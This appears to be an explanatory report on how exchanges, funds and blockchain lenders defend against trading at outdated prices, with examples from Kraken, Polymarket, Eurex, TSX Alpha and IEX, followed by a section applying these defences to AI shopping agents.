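Kraken checks orders as they arrive and delays any new order, or change to an existing order, that would trade immediately against a quote in the order book. It never delays cancellations or orders that can only wait in the book. If it delayed cancellations too, makers would lose their head start.

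Suppose a maker offers a contract at $100, and the delay in that market is 100 milliseconds:

1. The price on another exchange jumps to $101. Five milliseconds later, a fast trader's order to buy at $100 reaches Kraken, which holds it.
2. The maker's cancellation arrives 60 milliseconds after the jump and takes effect immediately.
3. Kraken releases the buy order 105 milliseconds after the jump. The offer at $100 has gone, so the order can trade only with other makers who have been slower to react.

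Letting traders cancel orders during the delay would create a new problem, because they could watch the market before committing to a trade. A trader could send an order to buy at $100 when there was no news, then watch other exchanges for 100 milliseconds. The trader would cancel if the price fell, or leave the order in place if it rose and hope that the maker was slow to update its quote.

A free look is a very short-dated option. For an asset with 60% annual volatility, the square-root rule values it at about 14 cents on a $10,000 order, assuming the maker doesn't react. Fees would cancel most of these gains. But the trader would pay fees only on the orders that went through, and a program could repeat this all day and keep only the trades that followed a large move.

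Kraken therefore makes held orders binding. A trader can send a cancellation during the delay, but Kraken applies it only after releasing the order and letting it trade as submitted. The cancellation then removes any part of the order that has not traded.

Kraken also had to block some less obvious ways for traders to get out of a held order. Traders can normally set their accounts to reject a new order that would trade with one of their own quotes. A trader could have used this setting to cancel a held order by placing a quote in front of it. Kraken now cancels that quote when the held order is released and lets the order continue. It also checks the trader's margin and position limit when the order arrives, so the trader can't get out of the order by changing an account setting during the delay. A customer can have at most 500 held requests at once across all its subaccounts.

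The delay has some drawbacks for honest takers. An order waits for the full delay even if the quote that triggered it disappears. If a trader changes the price of an order already on the book so that it would trade at once, Kraken delays the change, and others can still trade against the order at its old price in the meantime. In a quiet market, orders that trigger at a set price can also wait longer than the stated delay. Kraken's documentation gives detailed rules but no figures on whether the delay has narrowed spreads.

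### Polymarket keeps changing its delay

Polymarket has changed the delay on its short crypto contracts several times, and its choices are easier to trace than its reasons:

| Date | Taker delay | Related changes |
|---|---|---|
| Until about early 2026 | 500 milliseconds | Traders reported that it had disappeared |
| By early June 2026 | 250 milliseconds | From 5 June, traders could not cancel during the delay |
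| 17 August 2026 | 50 milliseconds | In the same month, contracts began to settle on average prices |
| 4 September 2026 | 150 milliseconds | None announced with it |

The evidence for the first change is weak. *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants* relies on traders who noticed the 500-millisecond delay was gone, one of whom said there had been no announcement. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers* also mentions the removal, but only as a user's suggestion.

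Only the June change has a reported reason. According to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026), bots had been submitting and cancelling orders to find out what quotes were available before slower traders could react. Polymarket made orders binding once the delay began, as Kraken later did.

Unlike the other system, Polymarket checks the trader's balance again when the delay ends and rejects the order if the check fails. A trader who could empty the account during the 150-millisecond delay could therefore get the order rejected and regain the free look, but moving money on a blockchain normally takes longer than that.

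Polymarket did not explain the August and September changes or publish measurements of their effects. It raised the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds within three weeks, perhaps because someone found the shorter delay inadequate. Comparing spreads before and after August would not by itself isolate the effect of the delay, because Polymarket had also made its matching faster in late July and introduced a new settlement method.

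Earlier in the year, Young recorded a median lag of 347 milliseconds behind Binance, which is longer than any delay the company has used since June. If makers are still that slow, a delay of 150 milliseconds leaves many of their quotes exposed. Polymarket (2026) chose 20 milliseconds for its perpetual futures, a different product with different makers. The company has not shown that any of these delays is the best one, so they should not be copied as if it had.

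### What happened when exchanges added delays

Researchers have better data from older exchanges. In June 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began to delay takers' orders in French share options by three milliseconds. Le Moign compared that year's trades on Eurex with those on Euronext, a rival without a delay, in *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024). The quoted spread on Eurex narrowed by 15.9%, but the spread takers paid fell by only 0.6%.

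Where investors could trade options on the same shares on both exchanges, quoted spreads narrowed by 8.5% on Eurex and 7.2% on Euronext. The quantity on offer at the best price rose by 17.3% on Eurex and 23.7% on Euronext. The improvement on Euronext was a surprise. In *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery*, Brolley and Cimon (2017) had modeled two competing exchanges and predicted that better-informed traders would move to the one without a delay and make trading there more expensive.

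Le Moign's rough measure of high-speed trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, so some fast traders probably moved to Euronext, where they may have increased competition. Something unrelated to the delay may also have improved both markets. In options that traded only on Eurex, high-speed trading fell but spreads and depth didn't change significantly, which is some evidence against the view that the delay itself narrowed spreads.

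The effect on trading volume is also uncertain. Le Moign reports a 5.1% fall on Eurex. According to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, an earlier version of the same research found a rise, and the French market regulator found no change. Eurex was evidently satisfied, since by February 2022 it had extended the delay to all its share and index options.

#### TSX Alpha and the disappearing quotes

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha shows how a delay can hurt takers. From September 2015, it delayed most incoming messages by a random one to three milliseconds. Makers who posted large enough orders and paid a higher fee could enter and cancel those orders without the delay.

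Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares, and four exchanges each offer 1,000 at the best price. The fund's software sends an order to each exchange at the same moment. Three orders fill immediately, but the fourth goes to Alpha, which delays incoming orders. Market makers on Alpha see the other trades, guess that a large buyer is active, and cancel their offers before the delay ends. The fund gets 3,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest. The only news the market makers reacted to was the fund's own buying, so they were not escaping old prices in the usual sense.

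Chen and colleagues studied 232 stocks and found that this happened often. In bursts of trading that used up the shares offered at the best price, takers got 85% of the shares quoted on Alpha before the change and 34% after it. Conditions also worsened on other exchanges, because their makers received more of the large orders that Alpha's makers were avoiding. Across the market, the quoted spread rose by 0.24 cents, from an average of about 3.5 cents, and the spread that takers paid rose by 0.17 cents. The increases were concentrated in higher-priced stocks with few shares on offer.

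Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, examined the same change in 240 stocks and found no material effect on trading costs across the market. They used confidential data that identified individual trading desks and compared the stocks with a matched group of US stocks. The average trade on Alpha grew from 150 shares to 260. Heavy institutional users of Alpha paid slightly more per trade, but more of their orders succeeded, and these institutions became less likely to send orders to several exchanges at once.

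Alpha also began paying takers and charging makers on the day it introduced the delay, which makes both studies harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues therefore compared Alpha with another Canadian exchange that had nearly identical fees. The two differed only when Alpha's quotes included orders exempt from the delay, which is convincing evidence that the delay let makers withdraw in time. It remains disputed whether the delay made trading more expensive across Canada, since the regulators' richer data show no such increase.

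In 2023 Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond. The pension fund's software can now send its order to Alpha one millisecond before the others, so that all four take effect together. TSX, which runs Alpha, reports that the share of institutional orders Alpha filled rose from 75% to 87% (TSX, 2023). Part of this gain came at makers' expense, because prices moved against them more often just after a trade. A random delay protects makers partly by preventing takers from coordinating their orders.

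#### Did IEX's delay lower costs?

IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and phased in stocks alphabetically by symbol, so researchers could compare stocks that had moved with those that had not yet moved. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average. Le Moign gives the reduction as 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3%.

However, each stock gained a new exchange and a speed bump at the same time, so some of the benefit could have come from extra competition. Zhu (2022) found that IEX's delay improved the market, but a similar delay at NYSE American, another exchange, made little difference. IEX also handles only about 2% of US trading, so a large effect on the whole market is less likely.

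The clearest gains come from measures stricter than a delay. In 2016, Aquis, a European exchange, banned trading firms from taking quotes on their own account. Aramian and Comerton-Forde compare the ban to an infinite delay and cite research by Qu, who found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and losses to better-informed traders fell by 16%, with no harm to other exchanges.

### Delays in live betting

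In live sports betting, a spectator in the stadium sees a goal seconds before someone watching on television, and can accept odds that the viewer has not yet changed. The betting exchange Betfair has long delayed bets during matches for this reason. Brown and Yang (2012), in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality*, found that longer delays led to narrower spreads, more money on offer and more betting. The wait seems to have bothered customers less than the risk of losing to faster spectators had bothered the people offering odds.

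Crypto.com, which offers contracts on sports results, delays bets by three seconds but exempts its market makers. According to ShareCafe, the company says that this "supports liquidity and fairness" and cleared the delay with the US derivatives regulator. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) says the exempt firms are often professional traders, who could change their prices before a customer's bet took effect.

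An exemption based on who sends an order is riskier than one based on what the order does. Kraken delays a market maker's order if the order would take another maker's quote. If Crypto.com exempts such orders, a market maker could use the three seconds to trade against ordinary customers' old offers as well as to correct its own.

### Last look

In currency trading, some dealers can reject a trade after a customer has accepted their price. Chen and colleagues describe this practice, known as "last look", as common but controversial. Dealers have a brief period to check whether the price still reflects the market, which protects them against fast traders who accept outdated quotes.

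Suppose a bank offers to sell euros at $1.1000, and a customer accepts for €1 million. If the market rises to $1.1003 before the bank decides whether to complete the trade, completing it would cost the bank $300, so the bank rejects it. If the market falls to $1.0997, the bank completes the trade and makes $300. The customer gets the euros only when the price has moved against them, even if they had no special information and weren't trying to be fast.

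This gives the maker the free look that Kraken denies to takers. The bank also learns that the customer wants euros before it has committed to selling any. It could then buy euros for itself, reject the customer, and offer a higher price. A bank that rejects many trades can also advertise better prices than it intends to honour.

A speed bump on takers gives makers much less discretion than last look does. On Kraken, held orders aren't in the book, so a maker has to decide whether to withdraw a quote from everyone without knowing which orders are waiting. With last look, the maker sees one customer's order and decides on that order alone. A fairer version of last look would reject trades after a large price move in either direction, so the maker couldn't keep only the profitable ones. TSX Alpha's makers were in between. They couldn't see a delayed order but could infer it from the buyer's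 trades elsewhere, an ability Chen and colleagues also call a last look.

### Batch auctions

An exchange that uses a speed bump has to choose which traders it will favour. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed the frequent batch auction, which treats makers and takers alike. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say 100 milliseconds, keeps them hidden until the interval ends, and then executes as many as it can at one price.

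Suppose a maker has offered 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news has raised their value to £10.03. A second seller offers 500 shares at £10.02. Four buyers send orders during the interval:

| Buyer | Arrives after | Shares wanted | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 millisecond | 1,000 | £10.00 |
| B | 5 milliseconds | 1,000 | £10.01 |
| C | 40 milliseconds | 800 | £10.02 |
| D | 90 milliseconds | 700 | £10.03 |

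The exchange then looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares on sale | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| £10.01 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| £10.02 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| £10.03 | 700 | 1,500 | 700 |

It sets the price at £10.02. C and D buy all the shares they wanted, and both sellers sell everything. A was first by a wide margin but gets nothing. In a continuous market, A would have bought the maker's 1,000 shares at £10.00 and cost the maker £30. Here the maker sells at £10.02 and loses only £10. If more buyers knew the shares were worth £10.03, competition would push the price up until the loss almost disappeared.

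The maker could also have avoided the loss by cancelling its quote at any time before the interval ended. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than another still has an advantage, but only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of an interval, or 0.1% of the time. Even then, several fast traders would have to outbid each other, so most of the profit would go to the maker they were buying from.

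Batching has drawbacks. An order waits 50 milliseconds on average, and traders don't know their exact price until the auction ends. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026) cites research that found batching improved liquidity but could make prices more volatile.

These drawbacks seem small for most investors, yet few stock exchanges have replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. One likely reason is that high-speed firms generate much of an exchange's trading, and therefore its fees, and can take their business elsewhere. Aramian and Comerton-Forde give the same reason for the small number of speed bumps. Many exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own, and those products would be worth less if a few microseconds no longer decided who traded.

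American rules may discourage long intervals as well. Brokers must normally respect the best quotes on other exchanges, but only if those quotes are immediately accessible. In 2016, the SEC decided that deliberately delayed quotes meet this condition only if the delay is negligible, and its staff set the threshold at one millisecond. Brokers could therefore probably ignore the prices on an exchange that held orders for 100 milliseconds, even when those prices were the best available.

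## How do markets keep outdated prices from being traded on?

Speed bumps and batch auctions change who wins the race to react to news, but they don't help a mutual fund that still uses 14-hour-old prices from Tokyo. The defences below either change the outdated price or stop people from trading at it.

### Estimating what a fund is worth now

Forward pricing stops investors from buying fund shares at a price they have already seen, but they can still predict the next price if the fund computes it from old closing prices from foreign markets.

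Fair-value pricing replaces those closing prices with estimates of what the foreign shares would sell for if their home market were open. *Predictable pricing errors and fair value pricing of US‐based international mutual funds* (2004) proposed a simple version for Japanese funds, based on the S&P 500 and exchange-traded funds that hold foreign shares.

Suppose Japanese shares have tended to open 0.5% higher for every 1% the S&P 500 has risen since Tokyo closed. If the S&P 500 is up 2%, the fund raises its price from $10.00 to $10.10. Japanese shares might then open 0.4% or 1.6% higher, so the fund's estimate will often be wrong. But a market timer can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low, so has no reason to trade.

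Estimates of how well fair-value pricing works vary. Ananth Madhavan of Barclays Global Investors, an investment firm, applied a model to the overnight returns of 10,000 foreign stocks in 2001. According to Financial Advisor magazine, the model estimated that fair-value pricing would cut the timers' profits by 91.7%, though this was not measured in funds that had adopted the method. *Effective fair pricing of international mutual funds* tested existing fair-value methods on 16 synthetic funds modelled on real Japanese funds sold in the United States. These methods improved on Tokyo's closing prices but left the funds highly vulnerable to timers. The paper's own method, which chose the best predictors separately for each stock, did much better.

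Funds were slow to adopt any of these methods. *An Introduction to Fair Valuation*, a guide from the American fund industry's trade body, the ICI, records that a few funds adjusted their Asian prices during the 1997 turmoil and that some investors challenged them for it. In April 2001 the SEC told funds to adjust a foreign price when a significant event had made it outdated. Investment Executive reported that many funds still weren't doing so when the SEC surveyed them in late 2003, after the trading scandal broke.

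Fund returns can be partly predictable even when prices are current. Blume and Keim (2006), in *Stale or Sticky Stock Prices?*, found that American funds mostly held shares of large companies, which trade too often for their prices to be stale. The funds' returns were still partly predictable because the market itself had momentum, which fair-value pricing can't remove.

Bond funds have a harder problem, since many bonds trade rarely and no related market gives a good estimate of their value. *Sitting bucks* (Choi, Kronlund and Oh, 2022) found that bond funds' prices were extremely stale and their returns predictable over days and weeks, particularly during crashes. In 2023 ICI estimated that the resulting dilution was typically very small, even in March 2020. ICI represents the fund companies, but its estimate is compatible with the paper's findings, because a predictable return costs other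 holders little if few investors trade on it.

### Refusing to use an old price

A lending program on a blockchain can protect itself by rejecting any oracle price older than a set limit. When someone tries to borrow, the program compares the time of the last update with the current time and cancels the transaction if the gap exceeds the limit.

Checking a price's age helps only if the age limit is short enough. Zellic's *Potentially obtaining a stale price* (2025), part of a security review, examined a derivatives program from Plaza Finance. According to a comment in the code, the program would reject prices more than a day old, but Plaza's governance could set the limit to any length. Zellic rated the risk as low and recommended capping the limit at one day. Plaza trusted its governance to choose sensible limits and changed the comment to match the code.

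For an asset with 60% annual volatility, the typical price move is about 3.1% in a day and 0.6% in an hour. A shorter age limit is therefore safer, but if it is shorter than the oracle's normal interval between updates, the program starts to reject good prices. A lender that rejects a price also can't liquidate bad loans, and an oracle is most likely to fall behind in a crash, when the lender most needs to liquidate them. An age limit also would not have caught Aave's misdated update.

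Some oracles avoid long gaps between updates by letting customers submit the updates. The oracle continuously signs new prices, and a customer attaches a recent one to their transaction. The program checks the signature and the price's age before using it. This way, nobody pays for unneeded updates, and the price is recent whenever someone relies on it.

A customer may be able to exploit this by choosing among several valid prices. If the program accepts any price signed in the past 60 seconds, a borrower can attach the highest one from that minute. The same asset's price typically moves only about 0.08% in a minute, so a small fee would usually cover the loss, but not in a crash.

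A price's age is also not always enough to show whether it is outdated. On a Saturday, Friday's closing share price is many hours old but still the latest, while a price that old at noon on a Tuesday probably means that the feed has broken. Polymarket therefore added a status of "open", "closed" or "unknown" to its feeds of share and currency prices, so that software can "tell a closed market from a stalled price".

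The status can be misleading. Two suppliers can report different statuses for the same share because one prices a product that trades around the clock and the other follows the exchange's hours. A notice that the market has closed can also arrive with the previous price and timestamp, so software that discards updates with repeated timestamps would miss it. And a "closed" status explains only why the price is old. If the company announces bad news on Saturday, Friday's price is out of date even though the status is correct.

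### Settling on an average

Age limits don't stop traders from manipulating a fresh price, as some did by pushing the price late in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. On 7 August 2026 Polymarket began settling its short crypto contracts on a time-weighted average price instead of a single reading. The average covered the last 30 seconds for five-minute contracts and the last 60 seconds for 15-minute and four-hour contracts. A week later Polymarket extended the five-minute contracts' window to 60 seconds. The opening price that Bitcoin has to match or beat is now also an average.

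The table gives the effect of three price movements on each kind of settlement:

| Movement in Bitcoin's price | Single reading at the close | 30-second average | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push adds $60 for the last 10 seconds, then reverses | +$60 | +$20 | +$10 |
| Real news adds $60 for good, 10 seconds before the close | +$60 | +$20 | +$10 |
| The price rises by $1 a second for the last minute | +$60 | +$45 | +$30 |

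The first two rows are identical because nobody can know at the close whether the rise will last. An average dampens a brief push only by giving little weight to recent prices, so it also lags behind a real move. When the price rises steadily, a 60-second average is 30 seconds behind.

A contract can therefore settle as "down" when Bitcoin finishes above its opening price. Suppose the opening average is $100,000, and Bitcoin trades at $99,990 until ten seconds before the close, then jumps to $100,040. The final average is about $99,998, so the contract settles as "down". This is reasonable if the contract's terms include the averaging rule, but a market maker who looks only at Bitcoin's current price will misprice the contract in its final seconds.

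The lag is more dangerous for a lender. Suppose a lender values a token at its 30-minute average price, and the price suddenly falls from $100 to $70. Ten minutes later the average is still $90. If the lender allows loans of up to 80% of that value, someone can buy the token for $70, borrow $72 against it and never repay. A longer average protects the lender from manipulation but makes its price more out of date.

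The change worked well for Polymarket. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second average. Before the switch, a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance lost 27% of the time when a large late push opposed it, and 0.7% of the time in cycles without such a push. After the switch, it lost 2.5% of the time with such a push and 2.0% without one.

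The researchers also followed 921 wallets they had labelled as manipulators. Those wallets' profits in manipulated cycles fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 after the switch. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the researchers had again selected wallets partly for their profits, and only 323 of them traded afterwards.

Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute, but the study found little sign that they did. They would have had to hold the price up six times as long while other traders sold to them.

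### Charging a fee

Polymarket had already tried to make sniping unprofitable with the taker fee it introduced in January 2026. The fee peaks near even odds, where a small move in Bitcoin changes a contract's value the most.

Published figures for the highest fee rate differ by a factor of two. Polymarket's changelog gives 1.56%, while Chepkova reported about 3.15%. The two figures seem to be percentages of different amounts. A hundred contracts at 50 cents cost $50 and pay out up to $100. Polymarket's help page lists a fee of $0.78 for them, which is 1.56% of the cost. But DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* quoted an earlier Polymarket example with a fee of $1.56, which is 1.56% of the payout, or 3.12% of the cost.

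The examples at 10 cents support this explanation. The earlier fee was $0.20, ten times the $0.02 on the help page, just as the $100 payout is ten times the $10 cost. It is unclear whether Polymarket lowered the charge within days or only corrected its examples.

Polymarket has since adopted a different formula:

fee = number of contracts × rate × price × (1 − price)

Polymarket set an earlier fee rate of 0.07 for crypto contracts. Since 20 November 2026, the rate has been 0.05 for five- and 15-minute Bitcoin contracts and 0.01 for other crypto contracts.

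A fee creates a band around each quote within which exploiting it doesn't pay. As *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) sets out, a taker who buys really pays the quoted price plus the fee. Suppose a maker is still willing to buy or sell at 50 cents after the contract's value has changed:

| Fee schedule | Fee per contract at 50 cents | Values at which the old quote is safe |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.78 cents | 49.22 to 50.78 cents |
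| Earlier crypto rate of 0.07 | 1.75 cents | 48.25 to 51.75 cents |
| Bitcoin five- and 15-minute, since November | 1.25 cents | 48.75 to 51.25 cents |
| Other crypto, since November | 0.25 cents | 49.75 to 50.25 cents |

These bands assume that the bot holds the contract until it pays out. A bot that sells earlier by accepting someone else's quote pays a second fee, which roughly doubles the band's width. Fees remove the small, frequent opportunities but leave the large ones. For example, if a jump in Bitcoin raises the contract's value to 58 cents, a bot that holds it until it pays out can expect more than 6 cents of profit under any of these schedules.

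Polymarket also refunds part of the fee to takers in its higher tiers. The top tier gets up to 60% back, which reduces the 1.25-cent fee to half a cent. If the top tiers go to the most active traders, as in most such schemes, the band is narrowest for the bots the original fee was meant to deter.

The fee didn't drive bots away, since Armani measured high bot shares after it began. Polymarket collected $23.7 million in fees across all its markets in the first 83 days. It kept most of that and passed about 20 to 25% to makers, which partly compensated them for being sniped.

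Honest takers pay the fee too, and some may leave. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared Polymarket's markets before and after each began charging it. Their main sample leaves out the short up-or-down contracts. They estimate that spreads widened by about 0.8 cents on a $1 contract and that a larger share of the remaining trades came from informed traders. Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate volume, fell slightly.

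If casual customers are more sensitive to fees than informed ones, a fee can leave makers with a larger share of informed customers and push spreads up. Polymarket said the scheme would do the opposite. But Qin and Yang warn that their statistical precision is implausibly high and that some measures were already changing before the fees began, so their results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

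Mutual funds have used fees in the same way. According to Financial Advisor, Zitzewitz's 2002 research found that charges for leaving a fund early helped somewhat, but market timers still made money after paying them. People who need their savings also pay these charges. "Anything that works to deter market timing harms other individuals," Blume told Knowledge at Wharton.

Swing pricing is a more targeted charge. On days when unusually large sums enter or leave, the fund adjusts its price so that the investors trading that day bear more of the cost. The SEC has allowed this since 2018, but Choi, Kronlund and Oh reported in a separate paper that no American fund had adopted it. They found evidence that funds instead changed the valuations of their holdings in response to flows, without announcing it.

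### Withdrawing a quote before it is out of date

A maker's request to cancel an outdated quote often arrives after someone has already traded on it, so some exchanges withdraw or change quotes for the maker. IEX watches the best prices on other exchanges and uses a published formula to predict when one is about to change. For example, if several exchanges have just lost their bids at $10.00, the remaining bids at that price will probably disappear too.

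Customers can choose an order type that responds to this signal. While the signal is on, IEX lowers a $10.00 buy order of this type to $9.99, so the customer doesn't have to react. IEX's 350-microsecond delay gives the exchange time to act on the prediction before a fast trader's order arrives.

If the alarm is false and the price doesn't fall, the maker has given up its place in the queue, and an honest seller who saw $10.00 finds that the offer has gone. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's approval of the order type in court and lost in 2022. IEX uses a formula that traders can read in advance to determine whether to withdraw an offer, whereas makers on TSX Alpha could watch a large buyer's other trades and decide for themselves.

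A simpler safeguard protects makers who lose their connection to the exchange. A maker's software sends the exchange a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. If the messages stop, the exchange cancels the maker's quotes. Without this safeguard, if a maker's internet connection failed for ten minutes, anyone could trade against its old quotes during that time. Polymarket offers this service.

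The heartbeat shows only that the software is running. If the market maker's price feed freezes while the connection stays up, the heartbeats continue and the old quotes stay in the market. A careful maker would therefore send the heartbeat only while its own price data are fresh. The safeguard also lets an attacker remove a rival's quotes by interrupting the rival's connection.

### Halting trading and cancelling trades

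Exchanges also have rules for prices so far off that something has probably gone wrong. American exchanges use price bands, which regulators introduced after a crash on 6 May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a cent. For most large companies, the band extends 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quotes remain at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

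A band that wide does not protect a market maker whose quote is 1% out of date. It limits the damage from rare, large errors, and the pause gives slower participants time to find out what has happened. In the United Airlines case, investors needed a few minutes to learn that the bankruptcy story was six years old.

If the news is real, though, a halt keeps people with good reason to sell from selling. It also creates more outdated prices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders normally value such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, which became harder when some of those shares had no current price either.

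Quotes that remain in the order book during a trading halt may be badly out of date when it ends. Polymarket avoided this when it closed for about an hour in April 2026 to replace its trading system. It deleted all open orders, so makers had to enter new ones. It did this for technical reasons, but it also meant that nobody could exploit an hour-old quote when trading resumed.

As a last resort, an exchange can cancel completed trades. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those just before the crash. Trades within that limit stood, so someone who had bought at 59% below the earlier price kept the bargain.

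Cancellation can hurt traders who did nothing wrong. For example, a trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $35 during the crash, when they had been worth $100 before it, and sold them at $60 as the price recovered. If the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand because its price was within the limit, the trader would owe 1,000 shares and have to buy them at about $98, turning a $25,000 profit into a $38,000 loss. Traders who fear this will hesitate to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

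On a blockchain, there is usually nobody who can cancel a completed trade, so Aave could only compensate its borrowers after the faulty liquidations.

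## Which market defences can protect AI agents?

An exchange can delay, reject or cancel an order because every order passes through its computers. No equivalent of the exchange handles everything a shopping agent does, since the agent may deal with an airline, a bank and a search engine within the same minute. Most market defences therefore work for agents only if the agent's owner, a seller or a payment company does part of the exchange's job.

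The table gives the nearest AI agent equivalent of each market defence. "Analogy" means no published study seems to have tested the defence on AI agents.

| Market defence | Equivalent for agents | Delay it addresses | What it needs | How it fails | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repricing an order before it trades | Re-checking just before an irreversible act | Tool-use delay | A live source, and software that runs the check | A short gap remains, and the page may not show the change | Yes, on web tasks |
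| Limit order | Cap that the seller or payment system enforces | All three | Someone who sees the final terms and can refuse | Allows overcharges up to the cap | In a database, but not in payments |
| Deadline on an order | Offers and permissions that expire | Tool-use delay | A clock both sides accept | Slow agents miss the deadline | Analogy |
| Age limit on oracle prices | Signed information with an expiry date | Retrieval lag | A publisher that keeps re-signing | The signed content can be wrong | Analogy |
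| Market status ("open" or "closed") | Stated validity interval | Knowledge cutoff, retrieval lag | Someone who knows when the fact stopped applying | Missing or forged dates | Yes, on questions but not purchases |
| Withdrawing an old quote | Deleting replaced facts from memory | Retrieval lag | Software that can match two versions of a fact | Deletes true facts or misses renamed ones | Yes |
| Fair-value pricing | Estimating a current value from newer, related facts | Knowledge cutoff, retrieval lag | Related data that move together | Useless for policies and ownership | Analogy |
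| Time-weighted average | Comparing several readings over time | None; it blocks brief manipulation | Time to wait | Lags behind real changes | Analogy |
| Batch auction | Collecting offers before choosing | Differences in reply time | Offers that stay open | Offers age while the agent waits | Analogy |
| Fee or wider spread | Safety margin in the agent's own prices | All three | A price for the belief | Does not deter sabotage | Analogy |
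| Speed bump on takers | Waiting before installing new software | None; it adds retrieval lag on purpose | Someone who inspects releases | Dormant malware, delayed fixes | Widely used, but nobody has measured the effect on agents |
| Trading halt | Pausing the agent | All three | A trigger outside the model | An attacker can set it off | In simulated trading |
| Cancelling trades | Refunds and escrow | All three | Someone who notices the mistake in time | Cannot undo a disclosure | Analogy |

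### When does a second look pay for itself?

Suppose a shopping agent can re-read a page for $0.01 just before it pays. Without the check, it would overpay by $100 on 2% of its purchases, an expected loss of $2 per purchase. The check is worthwhile when:

chance of an overcharge × size of the overcharge > cost of the check + cost of false alarms

Leaving false alarms aside, and assuming the check catches every overcharge, the gain per purchase is:

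| Chance of an overcharge | Size | Expected loss | Gain if a check costs $0.01 | Gain if a check costs $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $2.00 | $1.99 | $1.75 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $0.10 | $0.09 | −$0.15 |
| 2% | $1 | $0.02 | $0.01 | −$0.23 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $0.01 | $0 | −$0.24 |

If a check costs one cent and the possible overcharge is $100, the check is worth its cost when the agent would otherwise overpay on more than one purchase in 10,000. If the chance of an overcharge is 2%, the check is worth its cost when the overcharge is more than 50 cents. With a 2% chance of a $100 overcharge, even a check that missed one overcharge in ten would save an average of $1.79 per purchase after its own cost.

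False alarms can cost far more than the check. If 30% of pages change harmlessly before the click, and each stop costs 50 cents in extra model time, false alarms add an average of 15 cents to each purchase, and the gain in the first case falls to $1.84. If each stop instead takes $5 worth of a person's time, the gain falls to 49 cents. At that cost per stop, the gain disappears when about 40% of purchases set off a false alarm. Checking only the terms the user cares about would reduce these stops.

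The 2% figure also depends on what sellers know about the check. If an owner checks only purchases above $50, a dishonest seller can add a dollar to the cheaper ones. Random spot checks are also weak because a seller who gets caught loses only that sale unless the agent stops buying from them.

Re-checking has the best direct evidence of any defence in the table, since it eliminated every failure in Jiang and colleagues' 14 test cases. To close the remaining gap of 0.13 seconds, they propose that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the text and identity of the button it saw. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and otherwise report what had failed. Another proposal is to briefly freeze one part of the page.

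No standard browser has either feature, and freezing pages conflicts with how modern websites work. Neither feature would stop the agent from overpaying if the seller's server charged a price that the page hadn't shown yet.

### Who should enforce a spending limit?

Stock traders use limit orders to avoid trading at a bad price when their information is out of date. A trader who offers to buy at no more than $10 can't pay $11, because the exchange won't carry out the trade. An agent gets the same protection if the card company or the seller rejects any charge above a set limit, such as $600. A limit kept in the agent's own memory is less reliable, since the agent can lose it, miscopy it or apply it to an old price.

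Companies have started to build payment systems that could do this. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's payment protocol for agents, which more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop. The protocol uses cryptographically signed instructions called "mandates". If a mandate includes the price cap, the payment company can refuse any charge above it without relying on the agent.

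A price cap still allows some overcharging. If the agent sees a price of $500 and the user's cap is $600, the seller can charge $599. The agent could send a tighter cap of $505 for that purchase, which cuts the possible overcharge to $5, but the purchase would then fail whenever the price legitimately rose by more than $5. A price cap also doesn't cover other terms, such as whether the ticket is refundable, unless the seller or payment company can read those terms as well.

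Signed instructions can go out of date, so permissions, like prices, need an end date. For example, a user might approve a purchase for a trip on Monday and cancel the trip on Tuesday, but the agent could still hold a valid mandate on Wednesday.

### Offers and information that expire

Traders on Kraken can set a deadline after which the exchange rejects their order. Kraken checks the deadline after any deliberate delay the market imposes, so an order with a 50-millisecond deadline always fails in a market with a 100-millisecond delay. Similarly, an agent that takes 22 minutes over a task will usually miss a ten-minute offer it received at the start. It should request a firm offer near the end of the task, so that the deadline only has to cover the time between the final check and the payment.

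Expiry dates also limit freeze attacks, in which someone keeps sending a genuine but old list. The Update Framework, an open specification for software updaters that grew out of research by Justin Cappos and others, deals with this in several steps:

1. The publisher signs a small "timestamp" file that expires soon, perhaps after a day, and keeps replacing it.
2. This file identifies the latest list of releases.
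3. The updater downloads the timestamp file first and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
4. If the file has expired, the updater stops and reports a problem instead of assuming that nothing has changed.

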